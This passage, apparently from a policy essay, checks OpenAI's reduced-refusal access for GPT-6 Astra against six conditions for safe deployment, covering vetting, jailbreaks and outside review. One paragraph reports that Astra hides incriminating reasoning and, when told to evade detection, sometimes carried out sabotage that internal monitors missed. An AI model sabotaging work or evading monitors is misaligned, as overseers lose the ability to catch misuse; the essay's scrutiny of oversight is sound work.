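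### Six conditions, applied to Astra

The companies' own documents contain most of what a sound decision needs. Someone has to measure what the model can do with the restriction lifted and how well the remaining guardrails hold. They should also estimate how much the change adds to the risk from other models people can already use. After the change, the company needs monitoring that can detect misuse and a way to restore the restriction quickly. Someone outside the company should review the decision.

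OpenAI has reduced GPT-6 Astra's refusals for Daybreak Red customers and for Blue users whose organisation has Red approval. The table compares that decision with the six conditions.

| Condition | Public evidence | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Measured ability | OpenAI tested Astra with Daybreak Blue, and outside testers also found a large jump in skill | Yes |
| Measured guardrail strength | Tests of refusals and jailbreaks, but not of how well vetting works | Partly |
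| Added risk over alternatives | Astra can do things that the best open model cannot, but there is no public estimate of the added harm | Not shown |
| Monitoring | Checks for both misuse and actions the user didn't request | Mostly |
| A way to reverse the change | OpenAI can withdraw reduced refusals from one customer or from all | Yes |
| Independent review | Outsiders tested the model and its safeguards, but apparently did not review this decision | No |

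The guardrail tests mostly don't show whether it is safe to lift a restriction. Astra's resistance to jailbreaks is good evidence about the public version, but a customer with reduced refusals often doesn't need a jailbreak. Protection then comes from vetting, account security and the model's remaining refusals. In OpenAI's tests of those refusals, Astra with Blue completed only 3.5% of the most advanced requests. But OpenAI's published tests don't measure how often a dishonest applicant gets approved or a thief gets into an approved account.

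Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group is supposed to consider what other developers' models already make possible when it assesses added risk. It may have done so for Astra. A criminal with a stolen Red login would get more help than any open model could give, which is a good reason to keep the number of approved users small. Outsiders cannot see how much harm OpenAI expected from such a criminal, or how much it was willing to accept.

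OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use for outside customers, but the model has become harder to monitor. According to OpenAI, Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol did and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected by the company's internal monitors. A dishonest customer could give it a similar instruction. These problems weaken the monitoring but don't defeat it, because OpenAI's other checks also cover the request and the answer.

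Reversal is the easiest condition to meet because OpenAI controls the setting that reduces refusals. But it can't take back an exploit that a customer already has, so it matters how quickly OpenAI decides. In its legal framework, OpenAI commits to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions that might invalidate that reasoning. If it published those conditions for Astra, outsiders would know what should make the company restore the refusals.

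The clearest gap is the lack of independent review. The Michael Dukakis Institute, which wants a public registry of dangerous capabilities, credits OpenAI with disclosing unusually well, including facts against its own interest. But it objects that OpenAI set the Critical threshold and the scale it belongs to, and also does the assessing. This objection is now somewhat weaker for Astra's abilities, because the UK AI Security Institute has since independently shown how good the model is at hacking. It is still strong for OpenAI's judgments of its own safeguards and customers.

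On November 16, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The announcement came more than two months after Astra's release.

This kind of access doesn't guarantee that the public learns what the assessors find. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on companies' most capable internal models and on confidential information about how the companies monitored them, but METR could disclose only the non-public details that the companies approved. Some control is reasonable, because a full account of a monitoring system would help people evade it, but an assessor could still publish a plain verdict on whether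 the evidence supported the decision.

To give every Blue user reduced refusals on Astra, OpenAI would most need better evidence about its vetting. It should have some by now, since it has run trusted access since February and by April was planning to admit thousands of individuals. The useful figures would be how many approved accounts it has suspended for abuse, how many accounts have been stolen, and how long it took to notice.
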